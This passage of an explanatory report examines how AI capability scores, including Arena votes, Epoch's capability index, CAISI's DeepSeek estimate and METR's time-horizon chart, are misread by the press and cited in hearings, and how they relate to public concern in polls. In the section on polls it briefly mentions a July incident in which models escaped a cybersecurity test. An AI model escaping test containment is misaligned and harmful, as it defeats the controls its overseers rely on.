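The gap in vote-based scores shrank a great deal, but the report's chapter on technical performance warns that a model's standing on this leaderboard may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, an article for Fortune, did not mention this warning or say that the scores come from votes. Stanford's summary said that China "appears to have" nearly erased the lead, but Fortune's headline dropped "appears". Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed.

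Other outlets muddled the numbers. The Next Web (2026) contrasted the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks" in 2023, although a percentage of an Elo-type rating cannot be compared with a difference in test accuracy. United Nations University placed six developers within 25 points of each other, but Stanford had said this of only four, and the six were spread over 79 points. Rogelberg had correctly reported that GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 in 2023, but Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* (2026) described this score as a lead of more than 1,300 points, which would mean that GPT-4 won over 99.9% of the votes.

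That same week, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute gave a House committee a different figure, saying that China's frontier capabilities "are generally considered to be about seven months behind America's". The first footnote in his written testimony cites an Epoch AI analysis, which found an average lag of seven months since 2023. When he spoke, Mahmood didn't mention the source or say that the figure was an average over several years. AEI, a think tank, quoted his sentence as a description of the current gap, while the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* introduced it as something that "used to be the case".

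Two weeks later, the US government published its own estimate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Like Epoch, CAISI (2026) used a method based on item response theory, and it gave equal weight to five subject areas. DeepSeek's own selection of tests implied a lag of only about two months. Some of CAISI's results show how much this depends on the test:

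| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

Both models scored close to the maximum on the mathematics contest, so they would look equal to anyone who saw only that result. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because the agency committed to its tests before seeing the results. However, outsiders cannot check PortBench because it is private, and the agency belongs to a government that is competing with China.

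CAISI gave margins of error for the models' scores but not for its estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind. Epoch AI's data suggest that such a margin would be wide. In mid-2026, Epoch gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an ECI of 149.7, just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before V4 Pro. That gap is close to CAISI's estimate, but the interval around DeepSeek's score ran from 146.9 to 156.9. If the American models' scores were exact, the lower end would put DeepSeek about a year behind and the upper end about seven weeks behind.

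Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. Axios then cautioned that the lead might be slim, since DeepSeek's model was "only about eight months" behind. CAISI had not called the gap small. An index cannot show whether eight months is a little or a lot, because that depends on how someone wants to use the time.

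### Scores in hearings and official reports

Mahmood's footnote is direct evidence that a composite index has reached lawmakers. At the same hearing, Chan used results from "a wide range of industry benchmarks" to argue that China's best models were several months or more behind. CAISI goes further and calculates its own overall capability scores. It did so again for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but its report also has separate chapters on hacking, agent security, and safeguards, so officials who read all of it would not have to judge the model's danger from one number.

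According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that experts prepare for governments. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk. The report's readers therefore got this caveat along with the trend, but many news readers did not.

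None of these documents shows that a score changed a decision. A witness may cite an index to support a position that the witness and the committee already hold. The US–China figures are especially easy to use this way, because a witness can cite a small lead as a reason to protect it with tighter export controls, or a large one as proof that the controls work. Better evidence would be a lawmaker who changed position after a new result, or a draft bill whose scope was based on an index.

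### How presentation changes the message

Ranks don't show the size of the gap between models. In Epoch's mid-2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 second with 161.0, but both scores had uncertainty intervals more than 11 points wide. A headline about the new leader would have reported a difference too small for the index to detect reliably. Epoch also found that GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year, while no later model had held the lead for much more than three months. Frequent changes of leader produce more news stories, but they can happen at any speed of progress if the top models have similar scores.

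Scores have the opposite problem, because small revisions can look like events. Epoch's tables from around the end of 2025 and from mid-2026 give these values for three models:

| Model | Earlier ECI | Later ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 150.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 |

GPT-5.2 moved from last to first among the three because Epoch had added data and updated its method. Someone who compared the two tables might wrongly think that OpenAI had improved its model and Google had weakened Gemini 3 Flash. Rebasing an index can have a much larger effect than these updates.

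A change of scale can also exaggerate success. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-Bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. On its chart, 100% means equal to the human baseline. GPT-5.1 solved only about 76% of the tasks, according to the same chapter. A reader who missed the definition would think that models could solve nearly all of them.

When models approach the maximum score on a test, the line on a chart flattens, and progress seems to have stopped. If a model scores 96% on a mathematics contest, its successor can gain at most four percentage points, however much better it is. While scores on such tests were flattening, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, which had much more room for improvement. A journalist may report a plateau or a surge depending on which test's chart is in the article.

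For time horizons, the choice of axis matters most. On a linear axis that ends at 27 hours, the one-hour record of March 2025 is 4% of the way up, so nearly all progress seems to have happened since then. On a logarithmic axis from one minute to 27 hours, the same record is 55% of the way up, and steady doubling looks like a straight line. The linear axis better shows how many hours of work are at stake, while the logarithmic axis makes it easier to check whether the growth rate has changed. Opus 4.6's uncertainty interval would also dwarf every earlier result on a linear chart, because it extends 54 hours above the estimate and less than 7 hours below it.

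In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart correctly answered a basic question about the growth in deaths, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic chart. The choice of axis also affected people's worry and policy preferences. However, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found in Canada that it made no difference to support for confinement. An AI chart with a logarithmic axis would probably confuse many readers too, but the two studies' results conflict on whether the confusion would change which policies people want.

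CAISI's chart has a less obvious version of this problem, because its axis is marked in ordinary points but every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

### Experiments on concern about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested how news about AI affects people's views of its risks. They ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms, and participants were more worried about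 present harms throughout.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) gave groups of Americans, 2,440 people in total, forecasts that AI would match human abilities in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the 2026 forecast did little to change support for policies such as retraining workers or a universal basic income. If each group and a comparison group had about 600 people, chance alone could produce differences of up to about six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result does make it unlikely that reading a forecast once has a large effect.

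Neither experiment showed people a leaderboard, a capability index or a time-horizon chart. Readers have to work out what a score implies about danger, which they don't have to do with a headline about catastrophe. The timelines experiment is closer to a test of scores, since many people use METR's chart as a forecast, but its participants read a date instead of interpreting a trend. Both experiments also measured immediate reactions, while people who follow AI may see similar charts every week for years.

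Researchers could directly test how the time-horizon chart affects public views of risk. They could show one group the chart alone, a second group the chart with its confidence intervals and a list of the tasks, and a third group an unrelated chart. They could then ask all three groups about their concern, their expectations and their support for specific laws, and repeat the questions a month later. Comparing the first two groups would show whether leaving out the confidence intervals and task list changes people's answers.

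### What the polls can and cannot explain

Americans were uneasy about AI in 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more negative than positive views in every one. These figures measure different things, since someone can want slower development because of jobs without thinking about extinction.

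Capability scores also rose in 2026, but this is weak evidence that they caused the concern. Earlier polling does not show a simple link between scores and concern. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still about 50% in 2025, although the best ECI score had been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. If the public were reacting mainly to scores, concern should have kept rising.

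People had many reasons to worry about AI besides test scores. Both 2026 polls came within months of the July incident in which models escaped a cybersecurity test. The heads of AI companies regularly warn about their own products, and Coast FM noted that predictions of chaos were common in the industry. Many people fear for their jobs, even though the same report found little sign of AI in British and American employment statistics in February. Opponents of data centres often object to electricity bills and water use. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration cannot explain either poll, because it came out afterwards.

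Some of these causes are linked to capability. A model that is better at hacking gets higher scores, is more likely to cause a serious incident, and gives company leaders more reason to issue warnings. Concern and scores would then rise together even if nobody outside the industry ever looked at a leaderboard.

Rebasing an index can help separate the effect of its scores on public worry from the effect of the technology. When Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in January 2026, the top score fell by about 23 points while the models stayed the same. If people who follow the index had become less worried that week, and people who don't follow it had not, the score would be the likely cause. To test this, pollsters would need to ask the same people how worried they are and which rankings they read, before and after the next revision.
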